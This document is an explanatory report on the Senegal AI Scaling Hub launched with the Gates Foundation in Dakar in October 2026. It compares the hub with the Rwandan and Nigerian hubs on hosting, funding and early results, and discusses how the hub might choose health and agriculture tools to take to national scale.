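# The Senegal AI Scaling Hub: taking AI tools from pilot to national use

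## What Senegal and the Gates Foundation launched in Dakar

The Senegalese government and the Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest funders of global health, launched the Senegal AI Scaling Hub in Dakar on Thursday 29 October 2026. The hub aims to turn experimental uses of artificial intelligence (AI) into services that people use across the country. Its target sectors include health and agriculture.

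The fullest account of the launch is Ba (2026), *Sénégal et Fondation Gates lancent à Dakar un hub pour déployer l’IA*, published the same day by the Senegalese news site Senego. Boubacar Roger Thiam, the government's director for the promotion of the digital economy and partnerships, described the hub as a framework for coordinating knowledge, effort and resources. Ba took that description from another site, Thieydakar, so this account of his words is second-hand. The other speaker was Gabi Adotevi, a senior programme officer for digital public infrastructure, the shared identity, payment and data exchange systems on which many services can run. Adotevi apparently spoke for the foundation, though Ba does not name an employer. Adotevi presented the hub as one part of a wider agreement and said that its effects should appear gradually over the next few years in the digital services offered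 to the public.

According to Ba, the hub will bring together researchers, start-ups, companies and students around solutions designed in Senegal. These are mostly people who make tools. The list leaves out nurses, farmers' organisations and the ministries that run clinics and farm services, who would have to use the tools the hub spreads. Thiam also urged young and older people to sign up and learn the skills, though it is unclear what they would be signing up for, and spoke of recruitment into new occupations that would not necessarily be "glamour".

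Xalima's *Intelligence artificielle : le Sénégal veut passer des ambitions aux applications concrètes* (2026) confirmed the date a day later. English-language coverage followed on 6 November, when Whitehead's *Senegal and Gates Foundation Launch AI Scaling Hub in Dakar* (2026) described the aim as moving AI from pilot projects into deployed solutions. Someone who read only the English coverage could think the launch took place in November. No statement about the launch from the ministry, the foundation or the Senegalese press agency APS has been found, so the details of the day come from news reports.

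### Pilots, and why they stop

A pilot is a trial of a tool in a few places for a limited time, usually funded by a grant. Scaling means moving the tool from a pilot to routine use across a country, with lasting funding and someone responsible for it. A pilot can go well and still never scale, for reasons that have little to do with the software.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that twenty clinics receive a phone app that advises nurses on children with fever. The grant buys the phones and mobile data, and pays a developer to fix faults and a coordinator to visit the clinics and train new nurses. This works for eighteen months, and then the grant ends. The health ministry has no budget line for the phones or the developer because it never bought the app. The coordinator takes another job. The app does not exchange data with the records that clinics must keep anyway, so nurses have been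 entering everything twice, and they stop using the app once nobody asks them to continue. Nobody decided to end the project, but nobody was responsible for continuing it after the grant ran out. The developer needs a new grant, and funders are usually more willing to pay for a new pilot than for the upkeep of an old one.

Rwanda has a real pilot of roughly this kind, in which OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are paying to train health workers in clinics. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, said it would soon include other African countries, according to the Associated Press report *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026). That would make the pilot larger, but it would not be scaling in the sense above until a country's health service had taken on the cost and the responsibility.

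The Government of Senegal's *New Deal Technologique*, the national digital strategy that President Bassirou Diomaye Faye launched in February 2025, includes figures on how the previous strategy fared. It puts the execution rate for 2016 to 2025 at 12% for 69 projects and 36% for 28 reforms. If those rates count finished items, about eight projects and ten reforms were completed, after an investment the document calls colossal. The first cause it gives is weak steering, with no single framework for coordinating, monitoring and evaluating the work. It also lists information systems that could not exchange data, and duplicate spending.

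Those figures cover state projects, many of them surely much bigger than a clinic app, so they don't measure how often pilots fail. They matter because the same administration has to take over any tool that comes out of a pilot, and a ministry that struggles to finish its own projects will have difficulty taking on someone else's.

Foreign aid has also become scarcer. Suzman said in an interview in Nairobi that several European governments had cut aid at the same time as the United States closed its aid agency, and that filling the gap would take several years (Clarke, 2026, *Gates Foundation Deepens Africa Commitment, Betting on Local Institutions and AI*). The Gates Foundation plans to spend down its endowment and close by 2045, and Suzman said it wanted partnerships with institutions "that are going to outlive us". A tool that reaches national use in Senegal will therefore eventually need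 a funder other than a foreign donor.

### The Goalkeepers gathering on the same day

On 29 October the foundation also held a Goalkeepers conference in Dakar (BellaNaija, *In Gallery*, 2026). Goalkeepers is its campaign for the United Nations' 2030 development goals, which publishes a report and holds an event in New York each year. The conference, at the Museum of Black Civilisations, was the first Goalkeepers event in Dakar. In THISDAY's *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa’s Development Challenges* (2026), Chiemelie Ezeobi described an audience of innovators, policymakers, development partners and young entrepreneurs. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at the Kenyan clinic company Penda Health, told them that an AI tool in the clinic's patient records had flagged a baby's raised heart and breathing rates, which led to the discovery of a heart defect. She added that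 such a tool must never replace clinical judgement. In a discussion of why African countries need AI built around their own languages, Mamadou Ly, head of the Senegalese education organisation ARED, spoke about the difficulties of Senegal's schoolchildren.

Its theme came from the foundation's tenth annual report, *Make This Matter: AI, Equity, and the Choice We Can't Delay*, published in September. The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) argues that AI could narrow or widen the gap between rich and poor, depending on choices people are making now. The foundation predicts that, if left to the market, AI will be designed by and for the world's richest people. But it holds that making AI useful to frontline workers in poor countries is "within reach" and needs no great technical leap. In his introduction, Gates describes Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Rwanda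 who goes from home to home deciding whether a fever needs a clinic, often without tests or a doctor to consult. He suggests that a phone could help a worker like her recognise a dangerous pattern, know when to refer a patient, and see which medicines are about to run out. The foundation believes there is only a short time to influence who benefits, Bernard Momanyi of Capital FM reported in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

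The case for a scaling hub depends on the claim that useful tools are within reach. If the technology is nearly good enough, the main shortage is the work of getting it into clinics and fields, and a body devoted to that work makes sense. But a hub would spread the tools too early if they still perform badly in Wolof or do not change what happens to patients. Njeri's story illustrates what a good alert can do, but one case cannot show how often the alerts are right or how many children benefit.

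There are also reasons to discount the foundation's enthusiasm a little. In an August blog post, Gates acknowledged a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry. The foundation backed the report with a pledge of at least $1 billion over two years. Pollard notes that it concentrates more on spreading the benefits of AI than on paying for safeguards, although Gates accepts that the technology will help people commit fraud, run surveillance and mount cyberattacks. Suzman told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

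It is unclear whether the partners launched the hub at this gathering or at a separate event. The launch and the gathering had the same funder, city, day and subject, so pure coincidence is hard to believe. But Ba's report of the launch doesn't mention Goalkeepers or the museum, and the two people it quotes talked about a bilateral agreement and Senegal's own digital programme, while Ezeobi opens with a Kenyan clinician and the question of African languages. They seem more likely to have been two separate events timed for the same day, though a published programme from either partner could show otherwise.

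### From the New York agreement to the launch

The hub goes back at least two years. Faye and Gates met during the United Nations General Assembly of 2024 and agreed to expand cooperation in several areas, AI-assisted agriculture among them. On 24 September 2025, at the following year's assembly in New York, they concluded a partnership worth more than $10 million, according to Njoya and Quenum (2025), who cite the Senegalese presidency's own announcement. The presidency's statement, which Biometric Update's *Gates Foundation fuels Senegal’s digital transformation with $10M* quotes, set out three parts:

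- a universal digital identity;
- an AI hub "to drive innovation in health and agriculture";
- a delivery unit, which is a small government team that tracks priority projects and clears obstacles to them.

Ba listed the same three parts at the launch thirteen months later, in slightly more detail. The identity part now falls under a broader one on digital public infrastructure, and the delivery unit is to govern and monitor the state's digital projects. The agreement has also remained in place through a change at the ministry, where Samba Diouf now holds the post that Alioune Sall held when the strategy came out.

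In 2025 the presidency wanted a hub that would drive innovation, but in 2026 the partners launched one for scaling. Driving innovation means helping people invent things, while scaling means choosing among existing inventions and getting them into routine use. Ba's report includes both aims. It says the hub is to take AI beyond experimentation and also create tools designed by Senegalese for use across Africa, so that the country does more than adopt existing products. A hub could do both, but with a small budget it would have to decide how much of each, since a tool that has already come through a serious trial may well be foreign, and a new Senegalese tool would first need its own pilot.

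It is unclear how much of the hub existed before October. Clarke wrote in May 2026 that the foundation had "already established AI hubs in Rwanda and Senegal" and was talking to the Kenyan government about more. This was her own summary after interviewing Suzman and Paulin Basinga, the foundation's Africa director, and she gave no details of staff, premises or projects in Dakar. "Established" may mean only that the partners had signed the agreement and begun setting the hub up. Ba's October report supports this reading, because nearly everything it says about the hub is about its plans, and it names no tool that the hub has selected or tested. A small team may still have been working for months before the ceremony.

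### Where the hub sits in Senegal's digital strategy

The New Deal Technologique runs to 2034 and has four axes: digital sovereignty, digital public services, the digital economy, and Senegalese leadership in African technology. These contain 12 programmes with 50 priority projects. AI comes up throughout the document, but the passage most relevant to the hub is in the digital economy axis. There the government promises to speed up the move "From Lab to Market", with start-ups, researchers and industry working together to create, finance and deploy AI suited to local needs in agriculture, health, climate and the informal economy. The hub's two main sectors were therefore already in the strategy seven months before the agreement with the Gates Foundation.

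Programme 8 of the 12, the Senegal Digital Factory, is meant to support start-ups and small firms. Its motto is "from idea to product". In April 2026, at the opening of an innovation space for students at Université Amadou Mahtar Mbow, the government presented the Digital Factory as the next stage after the laboratory, which would turn the work of students and researchers into products for nationwide use, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026).

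The Senegal AI Factory is a programme within the Digital Factory. Bassene, in *New Deal Technologique : le Sénégal dévoile la « Senegal AI Factory »*, calls it the major component of Programme 8 and lists its aims as building national AI capacity, supporting start-ups, strengthening applied research and training local talent. Senegal presented it to foreign governments in Tokyo, at a meeting of the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, an international effort to agree principles for advanced AI. allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reported this on 3 August. Senegal's representative at the meeting was the director for the digital economy and partnerships, apparently the post Thiam holds.

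| Name | What it is | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| New Deal Technologique | National digital strategy, 2025 to 2034 | February 2025 |
| Senegal Digital Factory | Programme 8 of the strategy, for turning ideas into products | In the strategy; presented in April 2026 |
| Senegal AI Factory | Main component of the Digital Factory, for building national AI capacity | Presented in Tokyo in mid-2026 |
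| Senegal AI Scaling Hub | Joint body with the Gates Foundation, for taking AI tools to wide use | Agreed in September 2025; launched on 29 October 2026 |

The first three fit inside one another, but the hub's place is less clear. Ba puts it within the Digital Factory and says it shares the AI Factory's ambition, which leaves open whether it is part of the AI Factory or separate from it. The difference would matter in practice because the two overlap heavily. Both are meant to serve start-ups and researchers, so a start-up with a promising tool for farmers could reasonably approach either.

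The hub is also part of the agreement with the foundation, which spans several of the strategy's programmes. Digital identity comes under Programme 4, on digital public infrastructure, while digital health and digital agriculture come under Programme 11, on the use of technology in each sector. The hub is in Programme 8, alongside support for start-ups, but the services it aims to change are the responsibility of other programmes and ministries. For a tool to enter routine use in health centres, the health ministry has to want it, and the hub, which is attached to the digital ministry, can only try to persuade health officials.

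The government has tried to address this kind of division. It set up a Digital Governance Committee in March 2025 to coordinate the state's digital projects, and a year later it moved the strategy into what it calls the operational phase (Quenum, 2026, *Senegal Moves New Technological Deal Into Operational Phase*). The delivery unit in the Gates agreement has a similar purpose. Senegal's separate national AI strategy would add more bodies. The OECD's register of AI policies lists plans for a research and training institute, a national AI cluster due by the end of 2025, a governance body and an ethics committee. If all of these are created, the developer of a working tool will face several institutions that claim to help, and it is not yet clear which of them could commit the state to using the tool.

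## Who runs the hub and what it can spend

Ba does not say which organisation houses the Senegal AI Scaling Hub, who directs it, how many people work there or what its budget is. Thiam, who spoke for the government at the launch, works on the digital economy, so the digital ministry is the most likely host, but this is a guess based on the list of speakers.

The host employs the hub's staff, receives the grant and signs the contracts with developers. Whether the host is part of government affects how easily the hub can reach the officials who decide what clinics use. The Gates Foundation has backed two earlier hubs of this kind, in Rwanda and Nigeria, with very different hosts.

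### A government centre, a university or a ministry

Rwanda's hub came first. Its ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, signed the agreement with the foundation in early April 2025, at an AI summit in Kigali. The Rwanda Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which dates from a 2020 agreement between the government and the World Economic Forum, hosts the hub. There are 24 such centres worldwide, according to Devex's *Gates Foundation to fund AI scaling hubs in Africa*. iAfrica reported that the Rwandan centre comes under the ICT ministry.

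A centre like this can usually hire people and handle a foreign grant more freely than a ministry can, and its director can still turn to a minister for support. The Rwandan centre was five years old when the hub arrived and had just helped to organise the summit, so the hub had an office and contacts from the start.

But a government that creates a centre can also set up a new body alongside it. Rwanda's Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026. On 27 October, two days before the Dakar launch, President Paul Kagame appointed Olivier Twagirayezu as the agency's chief operations officer, as Alice Umutesi reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Twagirayezu had directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub since 2025.

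The new agency's job seems very similar to the hub's. Esther Kunda, a director general at the ICT ministry, said in an August interview that the agency would match public-sector problems with local innovators and give start-ups a way to test and deploy their products at scale. Germain Nsanzimana's article, in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), does not cover how the agency and the hub would divide this work. The agency may absorb the hub or just take its best people.

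Nigeria appears to have chosen a university to run its hub. The federal communications ministry announced the hub on 3 June 2025, according to *Nigeria Launches AI Scaling Hub with Gates Foundation to Accelerate Innovation* (Bilali, 2025). Digital Watch's *Nigeria launches AI Scaling Hub with Gates Foundation* adds that Lagos Business School is involved. The school is part of Pan-Atlantic University, a private university in Lagos. In November 2025 the Gates Foundation made a grant to the university's foundation for "the establishment and operation of a national platform in Nigeria" to scale AI in health, agriculture and education.

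The hub's name does not appear in the grant's stated purpose, but the country, university, task and three sectors all match. The foundation would be unlikely to fund a second national platform of the same kind at the same place, so this is almost certainly the hub's grant.

A university can keep a project going when ministers change. Its researchers can run a proper test, and a business school should be able to work out what a product costs to run. Academics may also find it easier than civil servants to tell a minister that a tool does not work, at least if their own funding does not depend on the tool's success. But no nurse or farm adviser works for them. Nigeria's communications ministry has a similar problem, since state and local governments run most primary health clinics.

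A department inside a ministry is closest to the state's decisions. Its officials can put a tool into government plans, ask for a budget line and approach other ministries as colleagues. However, civil service rules slow their hiring and buying, and their priorities can change with the minister. A department that promotes AI would also have a conflict of interest in deciding when an AI project should stop.

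Senegal has candidates of each kind. Senegal Numérique, the state company that runs much of the government's digital infrastructure, already receives money from the foundation. A laboratory at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar developed the design for a national language-model service, according to an abstract that the Senegalese government submitted in August to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In the abstract, published in ITU's *Governance, sovereign infrastructure and skills development* (2026), the government names the digital ministry as the leader of its AI strategy but does not mention the scaling hub, which launched eleven weeks later. Abstracts are short, but a hub that was already busy would have been an obvious thing to include.

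The foundation is willing to fund public bodies directly, so a government host would not be an obstacle to funding. In November 2025 it gave Ethiopia's state AI institute $350,000 over 24 months to develop, pilot and scale AI in health, agriculture and public services, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2025). That is under $15,000 a month, far less than either of the two hubs receives.

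Something like the Rwandan arrangement looks like the best fit for Senegal. The last digital strategy was weakly steered, which is a reason to keep the hub near the ministry, but the strategy's low execution rate is a reason not to put the hub inside it. This arrangement would settle only who employs the staff, and the hub would still need a way to get decisions from the ministries that run clinics and farm services.

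### Who can make a ministry act

None of these hosts can order a health ministry to adopt a tool. In most governments only the president, the prime minister or the cabinet can do that, though the finance ministry can use the budget to encourage or prevent adoption.

The Gates Foundation seems well aware of this. In the spring of 2026 it advertised for a *Deputy Director, AI Delivery & Government Partnerships-Africa* to lead its AI work in Africa. Success in the job would depend partly on whether governments trusted the foundation enough to provide "data access, institutional approvals, and operational buy-in", all of which ministries can give or refuse. The new deputy director would therefore deal with the ministries of health, agriculture, education and finance as well as the digital ones.

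The foundation also plans to supervise the projects closely. The deputy director is to manage a portfolio of projects, each of which must show evidence, readiness for use, cost-effectiveness and safety at set points before it continues. Regular reviews are to help the foundation's leaders decide "what to scale, stop, or redesign". A funder that reviews projects this way and decides whether to give another grant has a large say in how a hub's host spends the money, even if the host holds the bank account.

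The terms of the post are a small sign that Dakar is not at the centre of this network. The foundation has an office in Senegal, but it offered the post in Nairobi or, failing that, in Nigeria, Ethiopia or South Africa, and it listed French as "a plus".

Within Senegal, the delivery unit that is to monitor the state's digital projects may matter more than the hub's host. Suppose the health ministry has spent six months without deciding whether a new tool may connect to patient records. The hub's staff can write to the ministry again, but a delivery unit that reports to the president can add the matter to a list of stalled decisions. The health minister then has to settle it or explain the delay to the president.

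This depends on who the unit will report to, which is unclear. If its head reports to the digital minister, the health minister has little more reason to respond than before. The unit's remit could also be too narrow, because a start-up's app doesn't become a state digital project until some part of the state has adopted it, and the hub will need the most help with getting it adopted.

### Announced sums and committed grants

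The Gates Foundation's public database lists each committed grant with its recipient, purpose, amount and length. These entries are a better guide to what a hub can spend than the figures officials announce, which tend to be round numbers, are often ceilings and can include money that nobody has approved yet.

Rwanda's ICT ministry first put the funding at "up to" $7.5 million over three years, The New Times reported in April 2025. The ministry's newsletter, *TechHubChronicles* (2025), later omitted "up to". In October 2025 Yves Iradukunda, a minister of state, told senators that the funding had more than doubled to $17.5 million, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). iAfrica reported the new total from the same briefing as over $15 million, which may just be double the old figure. The amount in Rwandan francs, 25 billion, fits the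 higher total.

The table compares these sums with the grants in the Gates Foundation's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025) and *Pan-Atlantic University Foundation* (2025), both from November 2025. The monthly figures are simple averages.

| Hub | Announced | Committed grant | Length | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Up to $7.5 million over three years; later $17.5 million | $7,374,838 | 34 months | About $217,000 |
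| Nigeria | Up to $7.5 million over three years | $4,625,024 | 35 months | About $132,000 |
| Senegal | A share of "more than $10 million" | No separate figure | Unknown | Unknown |

Rwanda's grant is about $125,000 below the first announcement and two months shorter than three years, which is roughly what one would expect when a round number becomes a contract. The remaining $10.1 million of the later announcement is unexplained. Timing cannot explain it, because the foundation committed the grant a month after Iradukunda gave senators the higher figure. The foundation may be paying some of the money directly to the companies and agencies that run individual projects, or holding it for a later grant. Either would be normal, but no published breakdown confirms it.

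In Nigeria the grant is $2.9 million, or nearly two fifths, below the announced ceiling of $7.5 million. This gap is also unexplained, though the words "up to" allow for it. A reader who remembers only the ceiling will think the hub has much more to spend than its one visible grant provides.

Rwanda received a larger grant than Nigeria even though it is a far smaller country. This may be partly because five of the foundation's divisions back the Rwandan grant and two back the Nigerian one. Rwanda's grant comes to about $2.6 million a year for roughly 14 million people, or less than 20 cents per person. Nigeria has well over 200 million people, and its grant comes to less than one cent per person a year.

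Sums of this size can pay for a team that chooses tools, arranges tests and negotiates with ministries, with some money left for a few developers. They are too small to put a tool into every clinic in a country, so other budgets would have to cover the phones, the mobile data and the training of thousands of health workers.

### What the Dakar hub might have

The "more than $10 million" in Senegal's September 2025 agreement has to cover digital identity and the delivery unit as well as the hub. Web searches turn up no grant for the hub itself, though the foundation's full database may contain one, perhaps one that, like Nigeria's, doesn't name the hub. It may also be too early for a grant, since the foundation committed Rwanda's seven months after the signing and Nigeria's five months after the announcement. If the October launch was the equivalent step in Senegal, a grant could appear in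 the spring of 2027.

In July 2026, the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 million over 24 months to Senegal Numérique for access to digital public infrastructure (Gates Foundation, *Senegal Numérique (SENUM-SA)*, 2026). The grant therefore seems to belong to the identity part of the agreement and is not direct evidence about the hub.

We can make a rough estimate of the hub's budget by assuming that the agreement is worth exactly $10 million and that the Senegal Numérique grant comes out of it. A hub grant as large as Rwanda's would then leave about $1.1 million for the delivery unit and any further work on identity, while one the size of Nigeria's would leave about $3.9 million. The Nigeria-sized hub looks more plausible, and would have about $130,000 a month for three years. But the agreement is for "more than" $10 million, so the total could be a good deal higher, and the foundation could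 add to the hub's funding later, as it apparently did in Rwanda.

The whole $10 million Gates agreement equals about 0.5% of the budget for the national digital strategy, which Njoya and Quenum put at CFA1,105 billion, or about $2 billion. The authorities had identified CFA950 billion of that budget by September 2025, leaving CFA155 billion to find. The article's summary wrongly gives this shortfall as "$155 million", a mix-up between currencies. At the article's exchange rate, it is about $280 million, or 28 times the Gates agreement. The foundation's money could pay for a capable small team, but it won't fill the gap if the rest of the strategy's funding fails to arrive.

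The foundation's September 2026 pledge of at least $1 billion for AI is far larger. Koussa, in *Mondialisation de l'IA*, converted it to more than CFA568 billion, over half the budget of Senegal's entire strategy. But the pledge covers the whole world, including classrooms in the United States and research on new drugs. allAfrica reported that education and health care are each to receive about 40%, with 10% for agriculture and 10% for digital foundations such as datasets in neglected languages.

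None of those shares is specifically for scaling hubs or for Senegal. Health and agriculture, the Dakar hub's two main sectors, together account for half of the pledge. The hubs in Rwanda and Nigeria also work on education, so they could seek money from a further 40%. It is unclear whether the $10 million agreement, which came a year before the pledge, counts towards it.

### What the earlier hubs have delivered

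Rwanda's hub has had the longest time to produce something. Iradukunda told senators in October 2025 that the government would begin implementing it in 2026 and that the first applications would be running by the end of that year. The plans included five flagship projects, among them remote medical consultations and automatic marking of primary school tests. By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public report of any of them running as a product of the hub.

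The lack of news about a working service most likely means that Rwanda's hub is behind schedule or that its tools are still in testing. The government is keen to publicise its technology projects, and the first working service from the first hub in Africa would be easy to announce. The lack of news is still weak evidence, since a few dozen clinics could be using a tool without a journalist noticing. The departure of the hub's director won't help, although he may be able to do more for the same projects from the new agency.

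Early descriptions of the hubs can make them sound further along than they are. iAfrica called Rwanda's hub Africa's first "operational" one in the same article that reported Iradukunda's plans. About six months before the Dakar launch, the foundation mentioned "three established AI hubs" in its job advertisement. Senegal's must have been one of them, since the fourth, in Kenya, was still to come.

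At the launch of Nigeria's hub, the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, promised mentoring, resources and support for innovators. The hub's stated aim was to spread mature tools across the country instead of running isolated pilots. Neither the launch coverage nor the grant entry can show what came of these plans. Counted from the month of the award, the Nigerian grant runs until about October 2028 and the Rwandan one until about September 2028, so both hubs are a little over a third of the way through their grant periods. It is early to expect national services, but reasonable to expect a list of chosen tools and some test results by now.

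Kenya's hub does not appear to have started. Kenya was on the list of possible countries in April 2025, and a year later Clarke described talks with the Kenyan government as still under way. The foundation paid the Kenyan organisation Qhala Trust $50,000 in February 2026 for one month's work on national AI coordination across African countries, according to Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026), but the sum is too small and the work too general for this to be a hub.

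Meanwhile, the foundation is paying for similar work in Kenya without going through a hub. In August 2026 it committed $3,694,404 over 35 months to Amref Health Africa, a health organisation based in Nairobi, to help primary care workers take up AI tools (Gates Foundation, *AMREF Health Africa*, 2026). The grant averages about $106,000 a month for health care alone, while the Nigerian hub has about $132,000 a month for three sectors. Amref already works with clinics and health workers, whereas a new hub has to find partners who do. If Amref gets useful tools into Kenyan clinics before the hubs manage it elsewhere, Senegal's health ministry could reasonably ask why the money should go through a hub. The best answer would be that a hub can also work in agriculture and other sectors, while Amref can work only in health, and that a national body has a better chance of getting the state to take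 over the tools.

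## Choosing which tools to take to national scale

By early December 2026 the Senegal AI Scaling Hub had not publicly named any tool it had selected, and it does not seem to have published selection criteria. It will be able to choose from dozens of AI tools that Senegalese companies, students and researchers have built or proposed, though few have published results. Rwanda's hub has already picked five projects, which give some idea of what a government has to do for tools of this kind.

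### Start with the problem

At a meeting on AI agents in Nairobi in November 2026, Paulin Basinga, the Gates Foundation's Africa director, argued for restraint in deploying AI. "It is not every time you need to deploy AI," he said, according to Capital FM's *Gates Foundation Africa chief Dr. Basinga urges Africa to prioritise practical AI* (2026). He warned that technology could not replace investment in basic services, and that countries had to build up the data, skills and evidence to use AI well. The foundation is putting large sums into AI, so he had no obvious reason to play it down. His advice matters for an AI hub, which will be tempted to start from the tools because developers will keep bringing them in.

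The hub should therefore begin with a problem that harms many people's health or income and that the state already has a duty to deal with. It can then ask whether AI is the right remedy, for instance by imagining what would change if the tool worked perfectly. Basinga mentioned medicine distribution as something AI could improve. Suppose that rural health posts keep running out of malaria drugs. If the district orders too few because nobody knows how many each post uses, a good forecast would help. If the district knows the number but has no money or no truck, even a perfect forecast would not prevent the shortages.

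If AI does look like the right remedy, the hub can examine the evidence for a particular tool, including who tested it, on whom, and whether they measured anything that matters to patients or farmers. Medical advice needs much stronger evidence than job matching, because a wrong answer can kill someone. The tool also needs a named government official responsible for it, whose department wants it, can adopt it and could one day pay for it. Finally, it needs a way to reach users, such as a records system that nurses already use or health workers who already visit villages.

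A tool has to pass all five checks (problem, remedy, evidence, owner and route). If it has a 70% chance of passing each one, and the chances are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A jury that averaged the five chances would get 70% and wrongly consider the tool a strong candidate.

Officials can say in a meeting or two whether the health ministry wants a tool, while a serious trial can take a year or more. The hub should therefore look for an owner before it pays for a new trial.

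### Senegal's candidates

Grand Challenges Senegal, a funding programme, chose two of the best-documented health projects. The foundation of the Institut Pasteur de Dakar has hosted the programme since late 2022, with seed money from Canada, the Gates Foundation and the Pasteur Network, according to Grand Challenges Canada's *Transforming Public Health in West Africa*.

One of the projects, by Kajou Senegal, is a chatbot that would give health information to rural people. It would use a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write. Under the plan in the Gates Foundation's *My Daily Health*, users could type their questions or speak them in French or Wolof. Kajou would test the service by distributing 1,000 microSD cards, the small memory cards that fit into many phones.

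The other comes from Tech Care For All – Africa, whose app already helps hospitals manage staff training. The company planned to add ChatGPT to the app to turn written treatment guidelines into interactive lessons, and to pilot them in four large hospitals, according to the Gates Foundation's *Transforming Healthcare Education*. Tech Care For All described a training tool, though it could be mistaken for clinical decision support, which is software that advises a health worker during a consultation and leaves the decision to that worker. A training tool is somewhat safer, since a trainer may catch a wrong answer before it affects a patient, but any benefit to patients will be harder to detect.

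Mamadou Alpha Diallo of Cheikh Anta Diop University had a much broader plan. He proposed using ChatGPT-4 to analyse epidemic data, clinical records and research papers in order to predict outbreaks, assess policies and write messages for the public (Gates Foundation's *AI Applications in Infectious Diseases in Africa*). These are several tools with different users, so the hub would have to pick one before it could assess anything. The project came out of a worldwide call in 2023 that offered up to $100,000 per project (GeekWire's *Gates Foundation selects 48 projects for AI Grand Challenge grants*), which is enough for a prototype. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, so results from the original tool would be a poor guide to how a current version performs.

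No results from these three projects seem to be public. The teams may have finished their pilots and reported only to their funders, so the lack of public results doesn't mean the projects failed. The Gates Foundation helps fund both programmes, so the hub should be able to obtain any reports that exist.

Malaria surveillance has far more funding. In May 2026 the foundation committed $3,343,577 over 36 months to CIGASS, a centre for genomics and health surveillance at the same university (Gates Foundation's *University of Dakar* (2026)). That is more than 33 times the most Diallo could have received. The grant's stated purpose is to strengthen malaria surveillance in Senegal and French-speaking Africa. It does not mention AI, so CIGASS should not count as an AI pilot, but it may still be a better place to start than most of the pilots. Malaria is clearly a costly public problem, the centre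 should have much of the data a forecasting tool would need, and any tool its staff asked for would have users from the first day.

The most publicised projects are further from health and farming. In June 2026 the UN agency ITU honoured two Senegalese projects in its Innovate for Impact programme. Bassene (2026), in *IA pour le développement*, reported that one of them, DandéPlay, came second worldwide in the culture and AI category. DandéPlay uses AI to produce the standardised song data that helps music platforms pay African artists correctly. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact Interim Report 2026* (2026) also lists SunuLink, which matches people in Senegal with jobs and internships.

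A month later, the ITU selected 360 projects for another set of prizes, including eight from Senegal, according to *Sommet mondial de la technologie 2026* (Bassene, 2026). Two of the eight reached the final 90. One was Derem, which Bassene describes as an online trading platform. ITU's *Ministry of Communication Telecommunications and Digital (MCTN)*, a list of Senegal's exhibits, describes it as a way of turning savings and Islamic alms into investments. Because the two accounts disagree about what Derem does, its selection is little help to a hub deciding which tools to scale.

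Two tools on the list of exhibits look more useful to the hub. KadduCare turns voice recordings and handwritten notes into structured medical records, which could save nurses from entering everything twice. Jangalma, a learning platform with an AI tutor, works offline and has 200,000 users in middle and high schools. That is by far the widest reach of any candidate here, although the number of users doesn't measure how much they learn.

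None of these projects is a farm tool, so the hub will have to search harder in agriculture.

### What Rwanda chose

The middle column of the table follows The New Times's October 2025 account of the Rwandan hub's five flagship projects. The last column is mostly inference from how each service would have to work.

| Project | What it would do | What it needs from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine | Assess symptoms, give advice in Kinyarwanda, and offer remote consultations and digital prescriptions, including on basic phones | Health insurance that covers remote consultations, rules that let pharmacies accept the prescriptions, and clinicians to take the calls |
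| Medicine supply | Forecast demand, compare prices and assess suppliers for Rwanda Medical Supply | Data on stocks and patients, and buyers who act on the forecasts |
| Ultrasound | Let nurses and midwives estimate the age of a pregnancy and spot high-risk ones in under ten minutes | Scanners, training, and hospitals that can treat the women whom nurses refer |
| Farm advice | Advise smallholders on crops, pests, soil and markets by WhatsApp, text message, voice and local agents | Local weather, soil and price data, and farm advisers who stand behind the advice |
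| Marking of schoolwork | Mark photographed English and maths answers in grades 1 to 5 and find gaps in learning | Approval from the education ministry, rules for children's data, and phones for teachers |

Medicine supply looks the easiest of the five to scale. Its main user is a single organisation that is already responsible for buying medicines, and patients don't have to learn anything new. If it works, that organisation should see fewer shortages and lower prices, both of which it can measure. Telemedicine could reach more people directly, but it could stall at many more points because insurers, pharmacies and clinics would all have to change how they work.

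The marking tool follows similar systems in India, where schools completed 6.23 million assessments in a year. This is good evidence that teachers can use such a tool on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that children learn more.

Each of the Rwandan projects has an obvious public body to own it. Most of Senegal's candidate tools began with a developer, and it is often unclear which ministry, if any, has asked for them.

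### Senegalese tools or imported ones

Senegalese officials want tools designed by Senegalese people. Alioune Sall, then the digital minister, said in 2025 that the country should create its own solutions rather than only consume foreign technology, according to Socialnetlink's *Le Sénégal trace sa voie vers un futur numérique avec l’IA* (2025). Ba reported the same aim at the hub's launch.

The best argument for preferring local tools is that they are more likely to fit. Victor Gorom Ndiaye, head of Performances Group, told management students in Dakar in November 2026 that Senegal needed AI that included its own data, languages, land registry and farming knowledge, allAfrica reported. Foreign companies have little commercial reason to collect such material for a country of Senegal's size. A developer in Dakar can also sit with nurses and watch where they get stuck. Choosing local tools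 also keeps more of the money and skills in the country, and a minister will find it easier to defend spending on a Senegalese company.

But patients and farmers need a tool that works, wherever it comes from, and an imported one may already have passed tests that a new Senegalese tool still faces. AI Consult, the Kenyan tool in THISDAY's report from Dakar, would need to work in French, follow Senegal's treatment guidelines and link to the country's records, and evidence from Kenyan clinics might not apply in Senegal. Adapting it would still probably take less work than building an equivalent from scratch. A clinic that depends on a start-up may also lose its tool if the company goes out of business.

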